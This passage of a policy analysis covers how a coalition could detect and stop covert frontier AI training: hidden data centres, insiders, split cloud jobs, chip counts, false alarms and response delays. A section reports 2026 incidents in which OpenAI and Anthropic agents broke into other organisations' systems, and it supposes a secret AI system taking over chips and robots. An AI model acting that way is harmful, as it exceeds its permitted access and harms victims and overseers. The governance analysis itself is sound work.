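These estimates assume that the operator has not tried to avoid detection. If it has, Koopmanschap and Barten think a coalition couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they expect sites near the upper end to be difficult to conceal.

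Teague and colleagues examined a hypothetical seabed data centre with 100,000 H100e. In most open coastal water, its heat would disperse too much for a satellite to detect. A listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, which probably means inside the country's territorial waters, and the site might sound like a wind farm or pumping station.

Building an undersea data centre would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables such a site would need. Monitors could track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to make the pressure vessels. Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Some of the most common faults in such clusters require a technician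 to unplug and reconnect parts by hand.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would more likely put its data centre underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building, where repairs would be easier and deliveries and staff would attract less notice. A coalition would have a better chance of spotting an underground site while it was being dug. Agencies already have ways of sensing underground construction, Scher and Thiergart note, but these would not help a coalition find a data centre in an ordinary-looking factory.

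A data centre is often easier to spot while it is being built than once it is running, so a site finished before monitoring began could go unnoticed for years. This is a reason to keep old satellite images and building records now, even if an agreement is a long way off.

Purchases can also reveal a hidden data centre, which needs transformers, backup generators, chillers and network switches as well as chips. Suppliers in coalition countries could report large orders, and auditors could look for money that a company can't account for. But a government that buys from its own state companies could hide much of this from foreigners, and documents can be falsified.

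### People who know about it

A secret project needs people to build the site, maintain the machines and train the model. Published credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. These lists probably leave out builders, maintenance crews and suppliers' staff.

If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one did. If the project had only 30 people, and careful vetting and fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would be about 3%. These rates are invented, but they show why whistleblowing could be very effective against a commercial laboratory and nearly useless against a small military unit.

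An agreement could make staff more likely to report violations by offering rewards and anonymity. Regular private meetings between inspectors and staff would also help, because an employee who had to ask for a meeting would give herself away. In interviews, people might contradict one another or reveal something by accident. Nobody has a reliable lie detector, and Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing one because governments could abuse it.

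Without the other side's cooperation, intelligence agencies can recruit insiders, intercept messages and break into computers to look for unreported sites and false reports. But Harack and colleagues caution that these methods mostly reveal a country's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in computing and power, and seldom show reliably what its computers are doing.

All these methods can start with little preparation, which is a big advantage while the technical methods are unfinished. They may become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because a project will need fewer people who could reveal it. Baker and colleagues mention training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but would need a person to do it, and that person might reveal the project.

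### Training spread over many accounts or sites

A cheater could split a training run across several smaller sites. Newer training methods let groups of chips work longer between exchanging updates, so the groups don't need to be in the same building. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that this will soon work almost as well as training in one place. If so, inspectors would have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

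A developer can spread a run by renting chips from several cloud companies, or under several names, and keeping each job below the reporting limit. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid money-laundering rules. In their scheme, cloud companies record each job's total operations, its speed and the data passing between its machines. If any of these is high enough, the company marks the job as possible training. Software then adds up all such jobs from the same customer, including jobs that run one after another and parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total is too high, inspectors look more closely.

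A customer can disguise a training job by adding other activity, but can't remove the computing and communication that training needs. Seferis and Fist therefore expect the scheme to work unless the separate parts can train almost independently. Researchers had already cut the communication by a factor of about 500, but their tests used only four servers of eight chips each. Seferis and Fist argue that a frontier run would still exchange large, regular bursts of data even if communication were cut by a factor of 1,000.

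The scheme assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier run, and that they check their customers' identities and share what they find. The checks would have to detect front companies, which chip smugglers seem to have set up easily. The scheme can't work where a government runs the cloud company and wants the project to succeed.

It would also produce more false alarms under a strict limit. Seferis and Fist suggest that companies start marking jobs at 10^24 FLOP when the reporting limit is 10^26. Applying the same ratio to MIRI's ban would mean marking jobs at 10^22 FLOP, which three or four H100s can perform in 90 days.

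MIRI has studied the case of a cheater who owns the chips and keeps them in many small groups. The 16-chip limit in its draft treaty originally applied only to computing power. The treaty forbade linking smaller groups over the internet to train a model, but inspectors who found one group would have had trouble proving what it was for.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit to the computing limit, because someone could otherwise avoid registering by using slower chips with plenty of memory. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to register. If a chip has as much memory as an H100 but a third of its speed, 48 of them fit under the computing limit but only 16 fit under the memory limit. MIRI finds that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training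 a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

The network would then have tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, since any technician might report it and a surprise inspection of one site might lead inspectors to the others. That seems right, though the estimates are provisional because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller experiments, and MIRI released them before the full report.

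The argument is much weaker for a small run. The 320 H100s needed to reach MIRI's limit would fill 20 sites with 16 chips each. Even if spreading the work wasted three-quarters of the computing power, 80 sites would be enough, and a few dependable people could look after them. The memory rule makes a secret frontier project much harder, but a coalition shouldn't expect it to stop runs that only slightly exceed the limit.

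### Would states simply cheat?

Critics often object that a government could sign MIRI's treaty and then build superintelligence in secret. MIRI replies that the treaty's chip inventory and inspections would leave few chips for a secret project, and that any they missed would gradually wear out. The coalition could also monitor AI researchers, because perhaps only a few hundred people are essential to progress at the frontier. It could place auditors in former AI laboratories, much as American regulators keep inspectors at nuclear power plants.

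The rest of the reply is about political will. MIRI expects leaders who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to accept very intrusive inspections, and to threaten to destroy the data centres of any country that can't show it is complying.

How well this works depends on how many chips go unaccounted for. One member of MIRI's team guesses 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, and hopes that this would be too few to be a major concern. But at typical utilisation, 10,000 H100s can perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is 30 times the threshold above which MIRI would ban training, and 500,000 could perform 1,500 times the threshold. Even the low end of the guess therefore leaves enough chips for a serious violation, and 10,000 in one place is about the smallest number that satellites can be expected to find.

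Checks on researchers might make up for some of this, because a cheat with plenty of chips but no experts wouldn't get far. But MIRI acknowledges early research suggesting that about two-thirds of recent improvements in AI methods needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so inspectors couldn't rely on chip limits to expose the work. It also says the problem would become harder if AI systems could do the research, which is one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

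The argument about political will is strongest for countries that share MIRI's fear, and they are the least likely to cheat. A government that signed under pressure, or that thinks its own scientists can build superintelligence safely, would have strong reason to delay inspectors, though the coalition could still threaten it. MIRI's reply is therefore fairly convincing against the claim that any country could easily hide a frontier project, but less so against the claim that a capable state could hide a smaller project if it began preparing before the treaty.

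### False alarms

Suspecting the wrong building is also more dangerous when the coalition threatens to destroy data centres. Hidden sites are presumably much rarer than ordinary ones, so most of the sites that even a good test flags will be innocent.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary sites of this size and two secret ones, and that satellite analysis flags 90% of the secret sites and 5% of the ordinary ones. On average, it would produce 50 false alarms and 1.8 correct flags, so a flagged site would have only about a 3.5% chance of being a violation.

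Adding a second kind of evidence, from a test that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to the first's, leaves 2.5 false alarms and 1.6 correct ones. This raises the chance that an alarm is correct to about 39%. A third such test raises it to 92%, but by then the coalition has lost 27% of the real violators, because each test misses some. Real tests also tend to share errors. For example, a cryptocurrency mine resembles an AI data centre in both satellite images and electricity records.

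Searching for smaller sites makes the problem far worse. The same source estimates that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the size of a site with 100 H100e. With 20,000 ordinary sites, the first test would produce 1,000 false alarms for every 1.8 real violations if it were as accurate for small buildings as for large ones. It would be less accurate, so the actual ratio would be worse.

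How much the false alarms matter depends on whether inspectors have a right to enter flagged sites. If they do, a coalition could easily visit all 52. If they don't, each site could become a diplomatic dispute, even though 50 of the 52 are false alarms.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. The coalition could ask for an explanation, then investigate further or demand closer monitoring, and only later insist on a temporary shutdown or impose partial penalties. This would protect innocent operators from a hasty attack, but each step would give a guilty operator more time to finish a covert training run.

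## How fast a hidden project could advance

Whether a coalition has a year to act or only a month depends partly on how quickly a hidden project can turn its chips into a model. For a single training run, the calculation is simple:

run length = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

As before, the figures below assume 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips sustain) and a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP per second for an H100. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. A single H100 would need about 40,000 years for that. The table shows how long larger stocks of chips would take for the same run and for one ten times the size.

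| Chips (H100e) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 146 days | 4 years |
| 500,000 | 29 days | 292 days |
| 1,500,000 | 10 days | 97 days |

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, also assume 40% utilisation, but they double each chip's speed because developers can train with faster, less precise 8-bit arithmetic. That would halve every figure in the table. A project spread over several sites might manage only 20% utilisation, which would cancel out that reduction.

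The 10-day estimate in the last row is probably too short. Each adjustment to a model's weights depends on the one before, so beyond some point extra chips no longer shorten the run. But a project with several hundred thousand chips could plausibly repeat the largest runs of 2025 in a month or two.

A hidden project could not keep up with a superpower working openly. Berg and Ho estimate that an American national project with Apollo-scale spending could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100e would need 16 years for the same run, even with 8-bit arithmetic.

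### Why one run is not the whole project

A project with a large stock of chips spends most of its time on preparation. Berg and Ho report that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, and say that 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. A builder trying to avoid attention would probably take longer than xAI did.

Developers also run increasingly large experiments, and rehearsals called derisking runs, to find faults before they commit all their chips. Berg and Ho think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train and needed much more human effort than expected.

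Suppose a hidden project spends 16 months building its site, three months on experiments and 29 days on the main run. The run is about 5% of the total, so tripling the chips from 500,000 to 1.5 million would save only 19 days out of 20 months. With 10,000 chips, the run alone would take four years, and adding chips would shorten the project substantially. A cheater can also do much of the preparation before an agreement begins, or at legal sites, so that time has already passed when the coalition starts counting.

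If experiments need as much computing as the main training run, a project with 500,000 H100e needs 58 days on all its chips to produce its first model, and one with 100,000 needs 292 days. Running the finished model takes additional chip time. If the larger project divided its chips equally between experiments, training and running models, the training run would take about 88 days instead of 29.

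The cheater would end up with a model about as good as those anyone could buy in 2025. To gain an advantage, it would have to overtake what everyone else is allowed to build, and how hard that is depends on the agreement. Under MIRI's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, 10,000 H100s would pass the limit in three days, and 500,000 could in principle do so in an hour and a half. Under Plan A, legal developers would keep improving their models at an agreed pace, so the cheater would have to catch up with them while using far fewer chips.

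### The pace in Plan A

In *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) expect superintelligence in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments don't intervene. Under the plan, it arrives in 2040. A hidden project could ruin the plan by building superintelligence first, so they had to estimate how fast one would advance.

A hidden project would probably advance slowly because it would have so few chips. In one branch of the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips at the start of 2029, when the world has the equivalent of about 200 million and roughly half of those are used for AI research and development. Legal researchers therefore have about 200 times as much computing power, and could do in 18 days the computation that would take the hidden project ten years. This comparison exaggerates their advantage, because rival companies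 repeat much of one another's work and the agreement deliberately slows them down.

AI Futures Project also estimates how much a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress accelerates sharply. Its best guess is that a project with a tenth of the computing power would take six times as long to go through it, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is presumably less than tenfold because extra chips bring diminishing returns.

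Suppose a legal project with 5 million H100e could go through an intelligence explosion in one year. On this estimate, a hidden project with 500,000 H100e would take six years. If the legal project instead had 50 million H100e, and the second tenfold cut in compute slowed progress by the same ratio as the first, the hidden project would take 36 years, or between 12 and 64 at the ends of the interval. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the size of the legal project and on whether a ratio estimated for one tenfold cut still holds for two.

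According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The post assumes that China has hidden 1.5% of its own computing power. China had about a tenth of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, so the hidden share would be about 0.15% of the world's total, compared with the median estimate of 0.5%. If that assumption underlies the estimate of more than a decade, a project of median size would need less time.

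This is a central estimate, and the plan's authors don't treat it as a guarantee. One of them estimates a roughly 20% risk over the first ten years that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or is on track to do so and forces the members to respond. He also thinks that neither side may attempt a significant project. If the chance of an attempt were 50%, a 20% overall risk would mean a 40% risk once a project had started. Still, he worries more that the agreement will break down or decay, which a co-author gives about a 50% chance over the same period.

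The hidden project's pace would matter more if legal research had stopped altogether. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic proposed destroying the factories that make advanced chips so nobody could resume the race quickly. One of the plan's authors replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a lot under such a halt. He imagined a project that by 2040 had made its training methods 10 to 100 times more efficient and was a few years from automating AI research.

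In ten years, 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. With methods 10 times as efficient, that is equivalent to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP at the original efficiency, which is close to the computing used by Berg and Ho's national project. But most of the efficiency gain would come late, so the hidden project couldn't apply it to all ten years of computing.

The critic thought most chips break after about five years of use, so a project that couldn't replace them would gradually lose computing power. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 100,000 would shrink to 59,000 after five years and 35,000 after ten. He also argued that the halt would leave the cheater with less to seize. Under Plan A, a secretly built system might take over part of a huge legal stock of chips and robots, while under the halt it would have to build its own factories and armies, which other countries would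 notice and bomb. This seems a good reason to doubt a slow conquest by robots, but it does less to rule out a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which would take far less industry.

### What the hidden project can copy

A hidden project can use methods that others discover. Because methods can leak and chips can't, Plan A tries to get most of its progress from more chips and to slow the improvement of algorithms. But it would also publish the algorithms and training code of legal developers. Regulators and outside researchers could then check safety claims, and more companies could reach the frontier, which would keep power from concentrating in one or two of them.

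One of the plan's authors compares this arrangement, called total research transparency, with two more secretive ones. Under filtered transparency, selected auditors and researchers would see the methods while living in long-term isolation, and could send out only agreed safety information. Under algorithmic security, they would send out almost nothing. He estimates how much usable progress would reach a hidden project and how much safety-relevant information would reach the rest of the world.

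| Arrangement | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information available outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The published version labels the first column of figures as progress "defended" from leaking, but this must be a slip, because the totals are correct only if the figures are the shares that leak. He assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from the computing used in training, which a thief gets by stealing weights. For total transparency, half of 67% plus half of 10% gives about 38%.

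The half-and-half split is a guess, and the results depend on both it and the estimate for weights. If algorithms and data accounted for 80% of progress, the leak would rise to 56% under total transparency and 11% under algorithmic security. If half of the weights leaked, the total leak under total transparency would be 58%, even with the original split.

Suppose a hidden project working alone would take ten years to make a certain amount of progress, and every part of that progress is equally hard. The project would need about six years if it could copy 38% of the progress, and a little over nine if it could copy 7%. But copying can only bring it level with the legal developers, so to overtake them it must make some progress of its own, with its own chips.

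It is uncertain whether an agreement could slow algorithmic progress much if algorithms are published. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that governments could slow it by more than a factor of two. In his example, an Indian company publishes a vague account of a new technique and academics warn the American regulator, but rivals have probably copied the technique before the regulator's talks with its Indian counterpart make progress. Publication should discourage companies from investing in methods that competitors can copy at once, but another commenter reported that one of the plan's authors had accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

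### When training gets cheaper every year

The first table keeps the size of the run fixed at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In practice, the requirement falls as methods improve. If it falls by a factor r every year, then after t years

FLOP needed = original FLOP / r^t

Scher and colleagues cited a factor of three a year when they drafted MIRI's treaty. Some researchers think the rate is much higher, so the next table also uses a factor of 16 a year. It shows how many H100e a project would need to match Grok 4 with a 90-day run.

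| Years after the original run | Requirement falls by 3 a year | Requirement falls by 16 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 162,000 | 162,000 |
| 1 | 54,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 18,000 | 630 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 40 |

With methods improving at the slower rate, a cheater with 10,000 chips needs four years if it starts at once. It would finish sooner by waiting two years for better methods, because the run would then take 162 days. At the faster rate, the run would take 91 days after a one-year wait. After three years, five ordinary servers would be enough, and neither a chip inventory nor a satellite would reveal them.

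Both columns show how soon somebody can match an old model, not how soon they can build a new and more dangerous one. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10^29 FLOP with present methods. About 320 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of three each year, it will reach that level in ten and a half years. At a factor of 16, it will take just over four years. If an agreement slowed the rate to a factor of 1.5, it would take 28 years.

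This is why Astral Codex Ten argues that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other can work only until university-scale hardware is enough to train a dangerous model. After that, anyone could be hiding enough hardware. The post predicts that this will become a pressing problem within a few decades. At the rates in the table, it could happen much sooner, unless dangerous systems need far more than 10^29 FLOP or the agreement slows research.

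AI Futures Project says most of the uncertainty in its estimate for the effect of fewer chips comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. It also lists as an open question how much software progress would slow if nobody could run large experiments. Recent software improvements came from companies that were rapidly adding chips. If finding better methods requires large experiments, a hidden project couldn't improve its software as fast on its own and would depend on what others discovered and published.

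An agreement might exploit this by favouring methods that help only at large scale. AI Futures Project wants research into how to encourage such methods, since developers operating legally could use them and a small hidden project couldn't. It has not shown that regulators could identify these methods in advance.

### Stolen weights and borrowed answers

A project that steals the weights of a finished model can skip the main training run. This saves 29 days for a project with 500,000 H100e and four years for one with 10,000, so theft matters most to small projects. Training the stolen model further, with 5% of the original computing, would take the smaller project 73 days.

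A hidden project would also need chips to run the stolen model. If each copy needs eight chips, 10,000 chips can run 1,250 copies at once and 500,000 can run 62,500. A small project could therefore steal a model as good as any in the world but have far fewer copies doing research than the company it stole from.

In Plan A, legal developers pause and start scaling up again in January 2030, after the members are confident that they can prevent such thefts. AI Futures Project says the date isn't essential, since the members could stay paused longer. The plan does depend on the members eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. If they couldn't agree, the hidden project might steal each new legal model.

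A developer can copy some of a stronger model's ability without access to its weights by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Spectator Australia quotes a leaked memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of doing this on an industrial scale. Anthropic said it had found 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models.

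Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much distillation narrows the American lead. American developers used about 16 times as much computing for training as Chinese ones, which would imply a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead roughly in half, to about six and a half months. The article is a secondary account, so the figures need some caution.

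The Chinese developers are trailing in a race where both sides keep adding chips and publishing methods. The 13-month lead from 16 times the computing power is therefore weak evidence that chips matter much less than AI Futures Project thinks. A hidden project that couldn't buy more chips would fall further behind each year for as long as the legal frontier kept advancing. If the legal frontier stopped, distillation could bring the project close to it, and the project could then use its own chips to go further.

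Distillation also requires access to the stronger model. Under Plan A, legal models would be available to everyone in the world, including cheaters. AI Futures Project has proposed measures to limit what cheaters gain by distilling these models, and wants better measures.

### Automated AI research

A hidden project may now be as short of human researchers as it is of chips. If AI systems could replace those researchers, a small team with enough hardware would have the equivalent of a large research staff and might improve its methods far faster than the historical rate.

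*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report published by Forethought, argues that automating AI research and development could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, even if the number of chips stayed the same. Better software makes the AI systems doing the research more capable, and they then improve the software again. Progress accelerates if this gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

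A small difference in that balance greatly changes how long progress takes. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months, and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, then take about 13 months. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the last, the same improvement takes more than eight years. A hidden project working at one-sixth the speed would need almost seven years in the first case and about 50 in the second.

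Forethought's report examines two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. Forethought thinks developers could plausibly get around both, partly because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

The first obstacle would be much more serious for a hidden project than for a leading company. Even a project with plenty of artificial researchers might be delayed by a shortage of chips, because the researchers also need chips to run on. This is an argument for the AI Futures Project's slower estimate, which is meant to describe such a period.

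The speed of automated research is disputed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but say it is less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities. A coalition therefore can't rely on the "more than a decade" in the summary of Plan A, but it has no firm basis for assuming a few months either.

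The hidden project discussed so far is a small one at a secret site. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a large AI company that secretly automates its research. Such a company would already own data centres openly, so it wouldn't face the chip shortage that slows the project in Plan A. From outside, chips used to serve customers look much like chips used for internal research, and most of the construction would be finished before the rapid progress began.

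The essay suggests that a company might keep its project secret because it fears that its government would shut it down or take it over, or that rivals would race harder if they knew. The government might also want secrecy for military reasons. If one of the company's few remaining researchers warned outsiders, they might dismiss the warning as the usual hype.

There are good reasons to doubt that a company could carry out an intelligence explosion in secret. It may need real customers to improve its models, and it has to persuade investors to keep funding it. The essay's very rough central guess for the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion, within a range of $70 million to $2 trillion. Foreign spies would probably be watching too. The author finds these objections reasonable and thinks a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

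A commenter doubted that progress would jump as the essay imagines, and expected competition from cheaper models to reduce the value of each advance. The author replied that if a company's research accelerated while it kept releasing models at the usual intervals, progress might look sudden to outsiders even if it looked smooth within the company.

A leading company that cheats in its known data centres is in some ways a worse case for a coalition than a secret site. The company starts in the lead with millions of chips, while the hidden project in Plan A has 500,000 and starts far behind the legal developers. An agreement would have to rely on monitoring what known data centres compute, because an inventory of chips would not reveal the cheating.

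### A method that needs few chips

All the estimates above assume fairly steady improvement. A researcher might instead discover a fundamentally better way for machines to learn, and a superhuman system might then need only modest hardware.

Some people take the human brain as evidence that this is possible. A commenter on AI Futures Project's list of research questions put the brain's computing at about 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. At that rate, a brain performs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 25 years, which is below the level at which MIRI would ban training. About 320 H100s could do that much computing in 72 days. But estimates of the brain's computing are very uncertain, and nobody knows how to build a machine that learns as the brain does. The calculation also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before it learned anything. The comparison shows only that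 chip counts don't rule out such a method.

Another commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement thought researchers would probably find such a method if they could keep sharing their work freely. He therefore considered limits on giant data centres insufficient, and wanted to restrict the publication of new methods or, preferably, close AI laboratories altogether. Someone replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, which would make a breakthrough on small hardware unlikely, but gave no source. One of Plan A's authors pointed out that the plan already includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic research.

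Restricting publication would make it harder for other countries and small groups to copy a breakthrough, but also harder for the public to judge whether legal AI systems were safe. It would not solve the problem between the two leading powers. In the critic's version, Chinese and American officials would work in each other's laboratories, so both governments would learn of the method. Another commenter objected that each could then run it in secret on a small number of chips, and that neither would have a practical way to tell whether the other was doing so. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad news, and hoped mainly to delay the discovery.

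## From first sign to action: how much time a coalition has

To stop a hidden project, a coalition must detect it and respond before it finishes, so evidence that arrives near the end may be almost worthless.

Suppose a coalition has a 5% chance of detecting a project in any given month. Over 24 months, the chance that it finds the project at some point is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. If it needs six months to respond, only a detection in the first 18 months helps, and the chance of that is 60%. For a monthly chance p, a project of T months and a response of R months,

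chance of stopping the project = 1 − (1 − p)^(T − R)

A 12-month project has a 46% chance of being discovered, but only a 26% chance in the first six months, when the coalition can still stop it.

| Length of project | Chance of detection | Chance of stopping it, 6-month response | 3-month response | 1-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 71% | 60% | 66% | 69% |
| 12 months | 46% | 26% | 37% | 43% |
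| 6 months | 26% | 0% | 14% | 23% |

A faster response adds fairly little against a two-year project. Against a one-year project, cutting the response time from six months to one raises the coalition's chance of success from 26% to 43%. Doubling the monthly chance of detection to 10% instead would raise it to 47%, which is only slightly better and probably much more expensive. Better surveillance doesn't help against a six-month project until the coalition can respond in less than six months.

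Quick projects are also harder to deter. In the simplest deterrence example, a cheater holds back if it thinks its chance of being stopped is above 40%. A coalition that takes six months to respond would then deter the two-year project but not the one-year project.

The worst case is a developer that already has a data centre and needs only about three months to complete a training run. If the coalition takes one month to respond, it would need a 37% chance of detecting a run each month to stop 60% of such runs. Only continuous monitoring inside declared sites could plausibly achieve that.

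### Early signs and late ones

A constant monthly chance of detection is a simplification, because the signs change once the chips are installed. Before then, a project needs builders, electrical transformers and chillers, and its chips may go missing from an inventory. Afterwards, the building gives off heat and uses electricity, and more people know what it is for. But it looks much the same each month, so an analyst who mistakes it for a cold store once will probably do so again.

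Some projects will also be much better hidden than others. Suppose the coalition has a 10% chance each month of finding any given project in one half, and no chance of finding those in the other half. The average monthly chance is still 5%, but over 24 months the coalition finds only 46% of projects, compared with 71% if every project had a 5% chance of being found each month.

The timing of the evidence can matter as much as the amount. Suppose a project spends 16 months on construction and eight on experiments and training, and the coalition takes six months to respond after detecting it. If the monthly chance of detection is 7% during construction and 1% afterwards, the coalition finds the project 71% of the time and stops it 69% of the time. If the chance is 1% during construction and 12.5% afterwards, the coalition still finds it 71% of the time but stops it only 35% of the time.

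A half-built data centre may be legal, so evidence from a building site is weaker and the coalition would need longer to check it. Early evidence can still be useful. If checking took an extra six months, making the whole response a year long, the coalition in the first case would still stop 58% of projects.

Detection would probably be weakest in an agreement's first years. According to Astral Codex Ten, the devices for monitoring declared data centres under Plan A would likely take one to two years to get ready. A cheater with chips already installed could finish a training run before the devices arrived, unless the members switched off the chips they couldn't yet check.

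### From evidence to a decision

After the first sign, the coalition has to confirm the evidence, share it among the members, decide what to do, and act. In a six-month response, confirmation might take three months and each of the other steps one month.

Confirmation will often be the slowest step. Analysts may want new satellite images, a second kind of evidence or a source inside the project, because most buildings that look suspicious will not house a covert training run.

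Sharing evidence can expose its source. Under MIRI's draft treaty, members' own intelligence agencies would do most of the searching, and the technical body would pass their findings to both the American and Chinese governments. If one of those governments is the suspect, an informant's report would reach the people the informant works for. Agencies will be tempted to withhold evidence until they are sure, so the rest of the coalition will start responding late.

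Under the draft, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council then orders an inspection, the government must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could therefore arrive about a week after the accusation, which is only 8% of a 90-day run. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for members to wait for a ruling before acting alone.

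But the articles on inspections and disputes set no deadline for the Council itself, which needs consensus to act. The accuser and the accused must also both approve the inspectors, although the technical body would keep lists of approved people to save time. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, unless the Council changes the limit. If all 52 sites that a satellite search flagged in the earlier example were in one country, inspecting them under that limit would take more than two years.

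The procedure also starts by warning the suspect. During the last 24 hours, members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. This makes it hard to remove thousands of chips, but the suspect could still send a model's weights out over a cable. At one gigabit per second, a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send. The chips alone would still prove a violation at an undeclared site, but inspectors at a declared site might find only legal hardware and freshly wiped disks.

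A coalition can save time by preparing several steps at once and agreeing beforehand what evidence justifies each measure. For example, diplomats can prepare sanctions while analysts are still checking images. The draft agreement also lets any member act alone, which avoids the delay of a vote but removes a safeguard against mistakes.

At declared sites, a coalition can do better by stopping suspicious work first and investigating afterwards. The draft requires operators to power off chips when the technical body can't establish what they are doing. Switching off 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million, at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour each. A coalition could repay an innocent operator that much and still consider the precaution cheap. This option isn't available when the operator denies that the site exists.

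### Delays in the incidents of 2026

No government has published how long it took to find a secret training run. Dates are available for the AI incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Those dates can show how slowly information about an AI company's systems reaches outsiders, but not how long a hidden training run would go undetected.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed findings on 26 August.

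The other incidents took longer to come out. On 18 June, OpenAI agents gained access to the system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest break-in was in April.

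Imagine that a 90-day training run had begun on the day of each intrusion, and that outsiders had heard of it just as late.

| Incident | Began | First disclosure | Days left in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July | 85 |
| Medicare | 18 June | 10 September | 6 |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 30 July | None |

The fastest of these disclosures came from a victim, but a training run has no victim to notice it. The developers had complete access to their own records, which a foreign government would lack, and no obvious wish for the intrusions to continue. A coalition should expect to do worse on those grounds. But a 90-day run leaves traces for much longer than a three-day attack, and nobody had set up a system to look for these intrusions. A coalition with inspectors in the building might well learn of a run sooner than Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion.

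In the Medicare case, OpenAI had known for between 10 and 40 days before it informed the government. An agreement that relies on developers to report violations would need a reporting deadline, probably of hours or days.

### How fast each measure works

MIRI's draft treaty and *Superintelligence Strategy* both rank their measures by severity. Under the treaty, the Council could demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take "protective actions", with force as a last resort. Under *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state could escalate from spying to open hostilities without asking anyone. This is faster, but rivals would have no agreed procedure for deciding whether the evidence was good enough.

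The table gives rough judgements of how the main measures compare once a coalition has decided to use them.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Can the coalition undo it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for an inspection | Days to weeks | Yes | It warns the suspect |
| Closing cloud accounts | Hours to days | Yes | It cuts off innocent customers |
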